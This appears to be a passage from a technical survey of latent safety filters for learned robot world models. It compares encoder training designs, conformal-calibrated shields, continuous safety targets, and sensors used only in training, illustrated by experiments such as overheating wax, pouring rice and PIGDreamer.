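| Ball's position and velocity | 0.840 | 0.556 | 0.199 | 0.082 |
| Full true state | 0.600 | 0.259 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| Planner latent | 0.668 | 0.302 | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.643 | 0.318 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| Safety latent | 0.280 | 0.161 | 0.072 | 0.044 |

At the 2% level, the classifier on the full state refused 25.9% of safe actions, while the one on the safety latent refused 16.1%. The full state contains everything that decides whether a push is safe, but a small classifier has to learn from scratch how the ball's path, the walls and the block interact. The safety latent makes this easier because the encoder has already placed hazards far from safe actions.

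The filter on the planner latent rejected 30.2% of safe actions, compared with 55.6% for the filter on position and velocity alone, even though the planner latent contains almost no information about the block. The walls never move, so position and velocity already determine which pushes hit a wall. The planner latent, too, must therefore have helped mainly by encoding the same information in a form the filter could use more easily.

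The gap between 30.2% and 16.1% therefore reflects both how much information about the block is retained and how easily the classifier can read it, and the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes. The scene pairs are better evidence for retention because the scenes in each pair differ only in the block. Ease of reading also matters to an engineer deploying a filter, since the classifier and its training data are always limited.

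### Limits of the comparison

The three designs differ in more than the path of the gradient. The first two encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine them through learned attention, while the separate encoder is a convolutional network. The separate encoder was also trained to predict the time the ball takes to brake, in addition to the yes-or-no labels. Its position and velocity inputs bypass the image network, so all 16 image features can represent what the images add to those inputs, mainly information about the block.

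Two further runs would have separated these explanations: training the transformer on the safety labels alone, and training the convolutional encoder jointly with the world model. If the transformer still missed the block without competing losses, the architecture would be the problem, and joint training would look better than it does now.

The comparison also covers only one environment, with one training run for each of the first two latents and three for the separate encoder. Mootz and colleagues trained every encoder and classifier on an earlier version of the labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, then calibrated and tested on the corrected version. This affects all three designs, though not necessarily equally.

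Separate encoders did less well in other environments. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer from scratch on failure labels in simulations of a humanoid robot, a simple car, a robot among hazards and a car in traffic. Failure classifiers with this encoder were noticeably less accurate than those with frozen encoders, whether trained on large image collections or together with a world model. The 2,000 to 3,000 labeled runs may have been too few, because the images were more complex than those of the maze and transformers usually need a lot of data.

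Tabbara and colleagues had more success when they started from a pretrained encoder and, unlike in Nakamura and colleagues' filters, let the safety critic's gradient change it. This reduced violations in 16 of 18 cases. With a compact version of the DINOv2 features, the average number of violating steps per episode fell from 1.28 to 0.42 for the humanoid, from 4.96 to 0.60 for the simple car and from 48.6 to 30.7 for the robot among hazards. In the hazard task, the share of episodes that reached the goal also fell, from 44% to 26%.

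The filter could not use the old world model after the encoder changed, because the model's dynamics had learned to predict the original encoder's latents. The adapted encoder therefore has to run alongside the world model, like the safety encoder in the maze, but it doesn't have to learn visual features from failure labels alone. An encoder with a good failure classifier did not always make a good filter, so a designer still has to run the filter, though scene pairs and classifier accuracy are useful checks.

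### Checking constraints outside the latent

In all three designs, a classifier judges safety from a latent and an action. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the latent to predict a vehicle's path, then tests that path against a map of obstacles before each action. The vehicle is a simulated car or a tractor with a trailer, and the task is to park it. The world model is LeWorldModel, trained without safety labels and then frozen.

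1. The world model imagines the latents that a candidate series of actions leads to, and a motion predictor converts them into future positions and headings.
2. A decoder reads the encoder's output for the current image and marks each pixel as free or unsafe.
3. The system surrounds the predicted path with a margin for error. To set its width, Kim and colleagues took 1,000 held-out runs and recorded the largest prediction error in each, after scaling the errors so that different steps and coordinates were comparable. The 951st smallest of these values gives a margin that contains the entire path with a probability of at least 95%.
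4. A shield accepts the actions only as far as every position within the margin satisfies the constraints and the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards. Beyond that point, it substitutes the stopping maneuver it has already checked.

The decoder avoids two of the problems in the maze. Its training labels mark the unsafe areas in each image, so they cannot be predicted from the vehicle's position alone. It also uses the patch tokens, the transformer's separate outputs for each part of the image. LeWorldModel's dynamics use only the class token, a single summary vector, and the maze's planner latent is built on the same kind of summary. The patch tokens could still contain information about a block that is missing from the summary, although nobody has tested this in the maze.

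Kim and colleagues ran 96 trials in each of three settings: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real parking lot. JEPA-Shield parked successfully in 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of trials, with no violations in any of the 288. For comparison, they gave the same world model a post-hoc safety probe that predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle from imagined latents, and penalized plans with a negative predicted distance. This version succeeded in 29.2%, 35.4% and 57.3% of trials and was unsafe in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5%.

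The comparison put the probe at a disadvantage, because a planner can accept a penalty if the plan is otherwise attractive, while the shield rules unsafe plans out. An ablation helps separate the effect of the shield from that of the coordinates. Without the shield, but with predictions in physical coordinates, the tractor and trailer parked successfully in 60.4% of trials and violated a constraint in 34.4%. Moving from latent to physical coordinates helped the planner reach its goal, but most of the improvement in safety on this task came from the shield. When Kim and colleagues kept the shield and removed only the error margin, success fell to 72.9% and some violations returned.

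Zero violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The formal guarantee is narrower than the experiments. It covers only plans that the vehicle executes without replanning, and only at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions. It also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the test against the map never overstates safety. The calibration accounts for errors in the predicted motion but not in the map, so the shield can approve a path through an obstacle that the decoder missed.

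## Training on continuous safety quantities instead of yes-or-no labels

In the maze, the gradient from a yes-or-no label barely improved the latent. Three studies from September and October 2026 had more success training the encoder on measured quantities, such as a cart's position in meters.

Suppose a cart runs on a track that extends 2 m to each side of the center, and the encoder gives the same latent to a cart at the center and a cart at 1.5 m. Both are on the track, so both are labeled "safe" and merging them adds no loss. Now suppose the head predicts position instead and trains on squared error. If the two cases are equally common, its best output for the shared latent is the average, 0.75 m, which leaves a squared error of $0.75^2\approx0.56$ square meters on every such step. In general, the remaining loss is the variance of the quantity among the steps that share a latent. The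 encoder can lower it by separating states with different average values, even where no violation has ever occurred.

### How far safety can fall within a fiber

To measure what an encoder has lost, Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect in *Latent Safety Filters*. They start from a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative in unsafe states, and pick one reference state $s_z$ on the fiber of each latent value $z$. The defect is the largest amount by which the margin falls below its reference value on that fiber,

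$$D(z)=\sup_{s\in\Phi^{-1}(z)}\big(\ell(s_z)-\ell(s)\big),$$

where $s$ ranges over the states that the system can actually reach. For the cart, the margin is $\ell=1-|p|/2$, where $p$ is the position in meters, so it is 1 at the center and 0 at either end of the track. If the carts at 0 and 1.5 m share a latent and the first is the reference, the defect is at least 0.75. Unlike the yes-or-no version in the maze, this defect shows how bad a confusion is.

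The defect adds a term to the guarantee by Lutkus and colleagues, which lets the barrier function $b(z)$ fall to $-L\gamma/\alpha$ because of model error. If $b(z)\le\ell(s_z)$ on every fiber, the true margin satisfies

$$\ell(s_t)\ \ge\ b(z_t)-D(z_t)\ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The lower bound is negative, so a designer who wants the margin to stay above zero has to make the barrier stricter by the whole amount in brackets.

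### Detectability

An encoder can drop some safety-relevant information and still have a finite defect. Mootz and colleagues illustrate this with a system of two variables, of which the latent keeps only $x$. The hidden variable $y$ and the margin follow

$$\dot y=x-\rho y,\qquad \ell=1-x-\tfrac12 y.$$

Let $x$ stay at 0.5 and let $y$ start anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8. A barrier of $1-x$ then stays at 0.5. With $\rho=0.8$, $y$ drifts toward 0.625 and never exceeds 0.8, so the true margin never falls below 0.1. With $\rho=0.25$, $y$ approaches 2 and the margin approaches $-0.5$. With a negative $\rho$, $y$ grows and the margin falls, both without limit. The latent is the same in all three cases, and a model can predict it perfectly.

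Detectability rules out the case with negative $\rho$. It requires anything that can never be inferred from the latent to either fade by itself or have no effect on safety.

For a linear system $\dot s=As+Bu$ with latent $z=Cs$ and margin $\ell(s)=v^\top s+\text{const}$, a designer can check the condition by calculation. Take two states that differ by a vector $d$ with $CA^kd=0$ for every $k$. Their latents are the same now and remain the same, so a controller that uses only the latent gives both the same input $u$. Their difference therefore evolves as $e^{At}d$, whatever the controller does, and their margins differ by $v^\top e^{At}d$. If $d$ lies in the part of the hidden space that grows over time, this difference becomes arbitrarily large unless the margin ignores that part altogether. The condition is therefore

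$$v^\top d=0\quad\text{for every hidden direction } d \text{ that grows.}$$

If the condition holds, $\bar D$ is finite. Otherwise, no continuous function of the latent can be a valid lower bound on safety. The proof assumes that every hidden direction either shrinks or grows exponentially and that the visible part of the state stays bounded. The second claim also requires a small ball of possible starting states around a state whose margin does not rise forever. A designer can check the condition before training any controller or filter.

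Detectability is a weaker requirement than a latent that determines the whole state, and even a hidden variable that grows does limited harm if its effect on the margin levels off. The defect is infinite for the pole-only encoder described earlier, because the cart can coast any distance while the latent stays the same. The block in the maze is a borderline case, since its position neither fades nor grows. The margin can fall only a limited amount when the latent omits the block, but that is enough to turn a safe push into a collision.

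### A cart with and without a safety readout

Mootz and colleagues then trained small encoders for the cart and pole. Each encoder compresses the full true state (the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity) into two numbers. The encoder receives this state directly, so no sensor limits what information it can keep.

The training loss has three terms. One trains a linear model to predict how the latent changes, and another trains a linear controller on the latent to imitate an expert. The third, with a weight of 10, trains the safety readout, a linear map that predicts the cart's position from the latent rather than the margin or a violation label. Position is a more demanding target than the margin, because a cart at $-1$ m and one at $+1$ m have the same margin.

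In the comparison version, the third term has zero weight, and the researchers fit the readout to the latent without letting its gradient reach the encoder. Both versions use the same 40 expert runs, the same architecture and 30 matched random seeds, so they differ only in whether the readout's gradient reaches the encoder. SafeDreamer's ablations did not include this comparison.

| | Readout gradient cut | Readout gradient reaches the encoder |
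|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the position readout | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Estimated fiber defect (median) | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Margin for model error, $L\gamma/\alpha$ (mean) | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Encoders with a nonempty safe range | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The estimated defect fell by a factor of 25, and the two groups did not overlap. Both groups imitated the expert equally well, so keeping the position did not make imitation worse.

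The probe's error of 14 cm on a 4 m track is a typical error, while the defect measures the worst confusion between states. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to 1.6 m of track. Among the states the carts visited, the researchers found pairs with almost the same latent in which one cart was near the center and the other near 1.5 m. A probe can therefore have a modest average error even if the latent occasionally fails to distinguish the center from the danger zone.

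The last row of the table shows whether the guarantee leaves any room to operate. Mootz and colleagues build a barrier from the readout, lower it until it never overstates safety at a visited state, and check whether its highest value exceeds the sum of the two margins. The barrier can't exceed 1. For a typical encoder trained without the readout, the margins add up to $0.195+0.803\approx1.0$, which uses up the whole range. With the readout, they add up to about 0.38. Ranking the encoders by model error alone would have favored the wrong group, because average model error was somewhat larger for the encoders with the smaller defect.

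The count of 29 depends on $\alpha$, the rate at which the barrier may fall, which was set to 4 in the table. When $\alpha$ was 1, 2 and 8, the counts out of 30 were 3, 19 and 30. No encoder trained without the readout had a safe range at any of these four values.

These counts do not measure how safely the carts behaved. In 59 of the 60 cases, the controller kept the cart on the track from every tested start. The researchers excluded the remaining encoder, which was trained without the readout, from the count. In one run with that encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. The researchers also did not build a filter, and their estimates come from sampled states, so a nonempty range is not a certificate.

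The experiment shows that the gradient of a position readout changed the latent, but it does not show how much the continuous target matters. A third version trained on violation labels would have tested this. If the expert's cart never left the track, every step would have been labeled "safe", and the labels could not have given the encoder any information about position.

### Supervising positions in images

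The other two studies use camera images, and they measure task success, not safety. Both build on LeWorldModel, the JEPA with an anti-collapse term.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a task where the agent steers one ball to a target while another bounces freely. The trained latent encoded the free ball but had almost no usable information about the ball under the agent's control. A linear probe's estimates correlated with the truth at 0.997 for the free ball and 0.16 for the controlled one, and a nonlinear probe did no better on the controlled ball. Encoding the free ball was evidently enough to spread out the latents. This weakens the last section's suggestion that an anti-collapse term might have kept the maze's block in the latent, although the block, unlike the controlled ball, doesn't move.

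They then added a small head that predicts each ball's bounding box, the rectangle around it in the image. With this head, the probe's correlation rose to 0.997 for the controlled ball and fell slightly, to 0.995, for the free ball. The share of four-step plans that reached the target rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. The weight on the extra loss was 0.1, so a heavy weight like the cart's is not always necessary, though weights on different losses are hard to compare.

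Success also depended on the form of the target. Numbering identical balls is arbitrary, so the head predicts sums of sines and cosines of the box coordinates, which do not depend on the order of the balls. In scenes with three free balls, this target gave 81.2% success, compared with 55.0% for one that also described velocity, orientation and visibility. Random errors in the boxes of about 1% of the image width lowered success to 75.9%. Zhu and colleagues also kept the head shallow, because the encoder began to omit objects again when the head was slightly deeper. A strong head can probably extract positions even from a latent where they are hard to read, so training does less to improve the encoder.

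### One head for encoded and predicted latents

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, choose the training target from the task's definition of success. In their stacking task, a trial succeeds if the robot's hand is within 2 cm of its goal position and the cubes are within 4 cm of theirs. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent located the hand with a median error of 3.15 cm, which exceeds the 2 cm tolerance.

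They add a linear head $W$ that predicts the measured quantity $p_t$, such as the hand's position, from two latents for the same moment:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\Big(\mathrm{mean}_t\,\|Wz_t-p_t\|^2+\mathrm{mean}_t\,\|W\hat z_t-p_t\|^2\Big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent the encoder computes from the image, $\hat z_t$ is the latent the model predicted before that image arrived, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term trains the encoder to keep the position, and the second trains the dynamics to preserve it in its predictions. Using the same $W$ for both makes the two latents store the position in the same way. This matters because the planner compares a predicted latent with the encoded image of the goal. The researchers discard the head after training.

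A cost head like SafeDreamer's learns from encoded latents, but the planner applies it to predicted ones.

Zhu and colleagues also shared their head between the two kinds of latent and tested the effect. With three free balls, success was 73.6% when the head received only encoded latents and 81.2% when it received both. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the difference was less than one percentage point. Most of the gain over the original model came from supervising the encoder.

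Supervising the hand reduced its readout error from 3.15 to 0.14 cm. Whether the robot succeeded more often depended on what else was supervised. The table shows the original model's success rate over 2,000 stacking trials and the changes in percentage points. Hara and Suzuki separate trials in which only the hand has to move from those in which it also has to carry a cube.

| Supervised quantity | All trials | Only the hand moves | A cube moves too |
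|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| Hand | −1.30 | +5.92 | −8.24 |
| Cubes | −0.40 | −7.86 | +6.76 |
| Hand and cubes | +5.05 | +9.08 | +1.18 |

Supervising only one quantity helped in the trials that tested that quantity and hurt in the others. This pattern was weaker or absent in other tasks, but supervising every quantity in the success criterion never caused a statistically significant loss. Each row comes from a single training run. Five stacking models trained on both quantities, with different weights and seeds, improved by 1.35 to 11.35 points.

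Supervising only the hand also improved the readout of the cube it carries, because the two move together. But the bottom cube, which the hand never touches, became much harder to locate. The median error of its readout rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm, and the share of images with an error above 4 cm rose from 3% to 43%. The agent does not move the maze's block either, so supervising only the ball's position might leave even less information about the block in the latent.

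### A better readout is not always a better plan

When Hara and Suzuki used V-JEPA 2 as a frozen image encoder, supervising the hand cut the readout error for predicted latents from 1.18 to 0.58 cm. But the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%, and they could not explain why.

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of LeWorldModel on PushT, three of them with extra heads that predict actions. Linear probes performed almost identically on all four, but success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%, so probe performance was again a poor guide to success. The planner ranks plans by the distance between latents, and this distance can rank them badly even when every relevant position is easy to decode. A safety head reads the latent directly instead of using these distances, so the results matter less for a filter than for the planner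 that shares its latent.

A designer can also keep the head and compute the constraint from its output. Zhu and colleagues do this in their only experiment on avoiding collisions. Their head predicts the centers of the balls along each imagined plan, and the planner adds a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\ 2r-\|\hat p^{\text{ctrl}}-\hat p^{\text{free}}\|\big)^2$$

for each free ball at each step, where $r$ is the radius of a ball and the two vectors are the predicted centers. With five free balls, the share of runs without a collision rose from 79.8% to 90.6%, while the success rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.3%. Neither the training nor the penalty used a violation label, because the rule about when two balls touch supplied the constraint.

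### What reward heads add

A reward is also a number at every step, but predicting it may have little effect on the encoder. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) included a reward predictor in one analysis of a maze navigation task. Its loss fell to nearly zero early in training, and they concluded that it had a negligible influence on the latent. A loss near zero leaves little gradient, but they based their conclusion on loss curves and did not compare latents trained with and without the reward loss. They also write that the predictor was not used for training, so it is unclear whether its gradient ever reached the latent.

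A single number can be enough if it depends on the right feature, as the reward labels in Pendharkar's experiment did.

The part of the latent that the head uses may also matter. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*) trained a recurrent state-space model on 872 human-piloted runs of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly. They compared a reward head that reads both $h_t$ and $z_t$ with one that reads only $z_t$, the part that each new observation corrects directly.

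Smolyanskiy and Shock measure the share of the head's gradient that lies in directions of the latent that the current and next 24 observations can reveal. Restricting the head to $z_t$ raised this share from 0.22 to 0.28 on one graphics card and from 0.20 to 0.28 on another. The measure depends on how the latent is scaled, and correcting for scale roughly halved the increase on the second card. Planning did not clearly benefit. On the first card, the average return over the last ten checkpoints fell from 158 to 124. On the second, performance collapsed late in training with either head. Smolyanskiy and Shock have also withdrawn their earlier claim that the measure predicts such collapses. The experiment shows that the choice of input changes what the head relies on, but not that one choice is safer.

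The results on crashes are more relevant to a safety head. A crash gives a reward of −100. The head predicted about −80 after the model had processed the observation of a recorded crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model imagined the same crash 25 steps ahead. The head had been trained only on latents that already included the observation, so it was much better at detecting crashes than at predicting them in advance. Training it on predicted latents as well might narrow the gap, but nobody has tested this over 25 steps of a recurrent model, and errors in the dynamics may cause part of the gap.

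### Choosing a quantity and measuring it

A continuous safety quantity gives the encoder a training signal on safe steps as well as unsafe ones. This would help an agent with a working shield, because its data contain fewer and fewer violations. The agent can keep learning where the obstacles are without hitting them. But the signal covers only recorded situations, so an encoder that has learned positions in one part of the room may fail in another.

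The frequency of the signal is probably not the whole explanation, because the maze data also had a label for every action. Most of those labels could be predicted from the ball's motion, whereas nothing else in the scene predicts the block's position. A continuous target, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, can have the same weakness. In a narrow corridor the nearest obstacle is usually a wall, and the ball's position already determines the distance to it, so the encoder could predict the target well on most steps without representing the block. A separate target for the block's position would remove this shortcut. Nobody has trained the maze's world model on either target, so it remains a guess that this would have fixed joint training there.

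The quantity must also be visible in the input. Hara and Suzuki tried to supervise the joint angles of a simulated arm. The recorded angles did not reset after a full turn, so two identical images could have targets that differed by $2\pi$. The head's median error was 0.53 radians, ten times the tolerance, and the supervision did not improve success.

Finally, someone has to choose the quantity and measure it. A simulator logs every position. A real robot can compute the position of its own hand from its joints, but locating other objects requires motion capture or an object detector. Zhu and colleagues describe how to get bounding boxes from pretrained vision models, but their main experiments used exact boxes from the simulator. Some hazards are harder to express as a number. Hara and Suzuki leave open what to supervise when success depends on a condition such as contact or a firm grasp,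 and a spill poses the same problem for a safety head. Other hazards have an obvious number that the camera does not show, such as the temperature of a pan. An extra sensor could record it during training.

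## Melting wax and pouring rice: constraints the camera cannot see

An ordinary camera can't show that a pan of wax is too hot until the wax begins to melt, which is a late and indirect sign. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used such a pan to test latent safety filters, the runtime checks described earlier. Their paper first appeared as *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. A retitled revision added a second task, in which a robot tilts a bottle that may contain rice.

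The wax task has an estimation gap because the camera does not reliably show whether the wax is too hot now. The rice task has a prediction gap because spilled rice is easy to see, but the camera cannot show whether an opaque bottle contains rice before the robot tilts it. Let $Y_t$ be the violation label, $O_t$ the observations so far and $a_t$ the next action. An estimation gap means that $H(Y_t\mid O_t)$ is large. In a prediction gap, $H(Y_t\mid O_t)$ is small but $H(Y_{t+1}\mid O_t,a_t)$ is large.

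### Overheating wax

A Franka robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and can move it only up or down. An ordinary camera and an infrared camera sit on its wrist. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs under human control. Their software labeled a step as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. By then, part of the wax had usually visibly melted.

One DreamerV3-style world model was trained on ordinary images and another on both ordinary and infrared images. In each model, training is joint, with the gradient of the violation loss passing through the entire world model. The camera-only model therefore received information from the infrared image during training, but only as a one-bit label at each step.

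In the test, a simple policy held the pan on the hotplate, and the filter had to take over and lift it in time. With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20, so joint training on the labels was not enough here.

The camera-only filter did take over well below the limit, at an average brightness of 0.587, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was.

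### A policy that avoids seeing the failure

A simulated version of the task helps explain this behavior. A vehicle heats up when it drives over a hot plate, and it fails when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The infrared image shows the heat directly, but the ordinary image shows a burn only after the vehicle has left the plate.

Kim and colleagues started the vehicle cool and at rest on the plate. The filter with both cameras drove it off before it overheated, but the camera-only filter kept it there until it burned. In the camera-only model's imagined futures, burns appear when the vehicle leaves the plate, so the model wrongly predicted that staying was safer. The fallback policy chose to stay because it picks the action with the best predicted outcome.

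The policy's flaw was hard to predict from the model's ordinary test scores. On 16-step predictions, the camera-only model had an F1 score of 0.927, compared with 0.967 for the model with both cameras. It missed violations in only 1.2% of cases, and most of its errors were false alarms. These scores are averages over random driving, whereas the policy goes wrong in one particular choice between staying and leaving.

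### How much an image reveals

To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an image reduces the uncertainty about the label. Let $X$ be the encoder's output for an image and $H(P,Q)$ the average log loss of a linear probe on new data. The bound derived earlier, divided by the entropy of the label, gives

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}\ \ge\ \frac{H(Y)-H(P,Q)}{H(Y)}.$$

A value of 0 means the probe found nothing useful in the image, and 1 means the image determines the label. The researchers first adjust the probe's confidence on separate data, because overconfident probabilities would increase the log loss and make the image look less informative than it is.

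For the wax, the probe on ordinary images classified 87.0% correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.626, where guessing scores 0.5. These figures imply that the rarer label made up at most 17% of the test images, so always choosing the more common label would have been right at least 83% of the time. The normalized information was 0.221 for the ordinary camera, 0.801 for infrared and 0.853 for both. Infrared thus removed more than three times as much uncertainty as the ordinary camera, although its accuracy was only about ten percentage points higher, at 96.9%.

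Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal class sizes, but it still counts only whether a prediction falls on the right side of a threshold. Suppose half of all images have a yellowish tint, and 30% of those show overheated wax, while none of the others do. The best guess is "safe" with or without the tint, so balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as if the tint carried no information. But the tint removes 28% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is overheated, and a cautious filter could use it.

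The estimates are rough. In the simulation, infrared alone scored 0.909 and both cameras together 0.903, although adding an image cannot reduce the true amount of information. The wax figures come from a test set of only four runs. The probe also reads single images, before the recurrent network adds its memory. If that memory records how long the pan has been on the hotplate, the score of 0.221 may understate the model's information about the pan's temperature.

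### Infrared images in training only

Kim and colleagues then trained a third model. Its encoder receives only ordinary images, but its decoder has to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared image, so the robot needs the infrared camera only during training.

| | Camera only | Camera only, infrared in training | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan lifted (20 trials each) | 15% | 100% | 100% |
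| Wax brightness at takeover (limit 0.75) | 0.587 ± 0.303 | 0.522 ± 0.208 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The new filter lifted the pan every time, but it took over earlier than the filter that used both cameras, and at much more variable temperatures. It often interrupted the robot when the wax could safely have stayed on the heat. Its 16-step predictions had an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.986 with both cameras. The normalized information in a single image was about 0.15, no higher than without the infrared training.

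Kim and colleagues can't tell whether the latent improved or the dynamics did. The task suggests why lifting improved so much more than timing. Lifting the pan reduces the heat at any temperature, so the policy only needs to know what lifting does. A model can learn that from infrared recordings and apply it later without knowing the current temperature. Good timing requires knowing the current temperature, which the camera mostly doesn't show.

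The labels and the infrared images came from the same sensor, yet only the images produced a policy that lifted the pan. This fits the previous section's results on continuous quantities, because infrared images change with temperature even while every label is "safe". A model trained to predict only the wax's average brightness would show whether one number per step is enough, but Kim and colleagues didn't train one.

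### Pouring from an opaque bottle

In the rice task, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations tilts a bottle that is either filled or empty. A touch sensor on the gripper responds to the bottle's weight. A run counts as a spill if more than five grains land on the table.

The world model predicts features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and uses the touch signal to adjust its predictions. The camera-only version receives zeros instead. Unlike SafeDreamer's cost head, the failure classifier trains on predicted latents. The model receives three frames and predicts the next 13, and the classifier learns to detect spills from those predictions.

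At run time, the policy proposes a chunk of 16 actions. The world model predicts eight frames covering those actions, and the shield takes the highest spill probability among them. If this probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot executes the first eight actions and the policy plans again. Otherwise the arm stops.

On held-out data, the two models were almost equally good, with F1 scores of 0.988 for the camera alone and 0.991 with touch. They disagreed in fewer than 1% of cases, and the model with touch was right in about three quarters of those. Most of the held-out cases were probably easy because the bottle was upright or rice was already falling. The scores don't reflect an important failure of the camera-only model, which predicted a lower spill probability than the model with touch did for many action chunks that actually caused a spill.

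To address this gap, Kim and colleagues calibrated the threshold without changing the latent. They recorded 50 spills and allowed the shield to accept at most 12% of chunks that lead to a spill. By the conformal rule given earlier, $k=\lfloor0.12\times51\rfloor=6$, so $\epsilon$ is the sixth-lowest probability that the model assigned to a real spill. This was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. The camera-only shield therefore has to stop the arm even when the predicted risk is only 2%.

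| Share of 50 trials in which the robot poured | Filled bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both shields came close to the 12% target on filled bottles. The camera-only shield treated empty bottles almost the same way, as expected if the model can't tell them from filled ones, and it blocked 82% of the harmless pours. Adding touch reduced this to 40%. Calibrating a threshold can't supply the missing information, so it made the camera-only robot safer by making it refuse nearly every pour.

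The adaptive filter in *When World Models Lie* would react too late here, because a full bottle and an empty one look the same until the rice falls. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead makes the filter cautious during training by optimizing it against unfavorable changes to the predicted latent. This improved safety in a deterministic system where the uncertainty came only from limited observations and model error. Such a filter could guard against the possibility that a bottle is full, but it still couldn't tell when one is empty.

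### When a sensor used only in training can help

Once the infrared camera is gone, the model has to infer the temperature from cues such as the slight change in the wax's color as it melts, the height of the pan, and the time the pan has spent on the hotplate. Training on infrared images favors an encoder that detects the color change and a recurrent network that tracks the time.

*Informed POMDP* (2023) puts this idea into a general form. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the true state. The informed version adds a signal $i_t$ that is available in training and includes everything in the observation. The model learns to predict the next reward and the next signal from the history of observations and actions,

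$$p(r_t,i_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t),$$

where $h_t$ now stands for that history. A version of Dreamer trained this way learned faster and performed better in many environments, but worse in some.

The extra signal helps most when the agent's observations contain something it would otherwise miss. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained recurrent agents on tasks with a known hidden state. Training them to predict that state added almost nothing on simple tasks, where they already recovered it from the reward, and helped more on tasks where they had failed to recover it. In one harder task, the researchers added an observation that revealed a little about the hidden state. The average reward was 0.90 with this observation alone and 0.93 when the agent also had to predict it. Most of the benefit in that task came from having the information rather than from the extra loss.

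By the data-processing limit, no training signal can make the latent more informative than the observations. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the observation contains no information about the extra signal, the usual decoder, a Gaussian with fixed variance, learns only the signal's average. Suppose a camera-only model has to predict the weight of the rice in a bottle from images that don't show how full it is. The weight is 0 for an empty bottle and 1 for a full one, and both are equally common. The model's best prediction for every bottle is 0.5, which corresponds to a half-full bottle that never occurs in the data.

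To avoid this, Lambrechts and colleagues add a second encoder that receives the extra signal in training. Its latents can distinguish full bottles from empty ones, and the prior learns how often each occurs. The ordinary encoder then learns to match the prior. In principle, the model could imagine full and empty bottles in the right proportions, the best any camera-only model can do. In tests that measured reward but not safety, with five runs per environment, this version of Dreamer matched or outperformed both the plain and the informed version in all but four environments. Training took about 20% longer.

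If neither the current image nor the history contains the information, the robot needs another sensor at run time. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), which presents a large world model for robot arms, reaches a similar conclusion about contacts, applied forces and grasp stability, and suggests adding touch, force or depth sensors.

### PIGDreamer

Simulators can supply much more than an infrared image because they contain the complete state. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this privileged information, such as hazard positions and the robot's velocity, to train a safe agent that later sees only a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. The system extends DreamerV3 and controls cost with a Lagrange multiplier, as SafeDreamer does.

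It trains two world models side by side. One works from the camera image and the other from the privileged state. The camera model has two versions of its latent:

1. The encoder computes the ordinary latent $s^-$ from the camera image and the model's memory. The policy uses only this one.
2. In training, a second network computes an oracle latent $s^*$ from the same inputs plus the privileged state.
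3. The decoder reconstructs both the image and the privileged state from $s^*$.
4. An alignment loss pulls the two latents together:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}[s^*\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s^-)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(s^*)\,\|\,s^-].$$

The hyperparameter table appears to set $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, so the loss mainly moves the camera latent toward the oracle. The first term, which has the smaller weight, moves the oracle toward the camera latent. If a fact is in the privileged state but not in the image, the camera latent can at best represent the probability of each answer. With two equally likely answers, each divergence stays at $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats as long as the oracle encodes the correct one. The first term therefore discourages the oracle from encoding facts that the camera model can never learn. The camera latent also doesn't have to reconstruct the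 privileged state, which Huang, Wang and colleagues consider more robust when that state contains much more than the image.

The cost heads, reward heads and critics also use privileged information. During imagination, both world models advance 15 steps with the same actions, so the critics can evaluate a policy that has less information than they do. After training, only the camera model and the policy remain.

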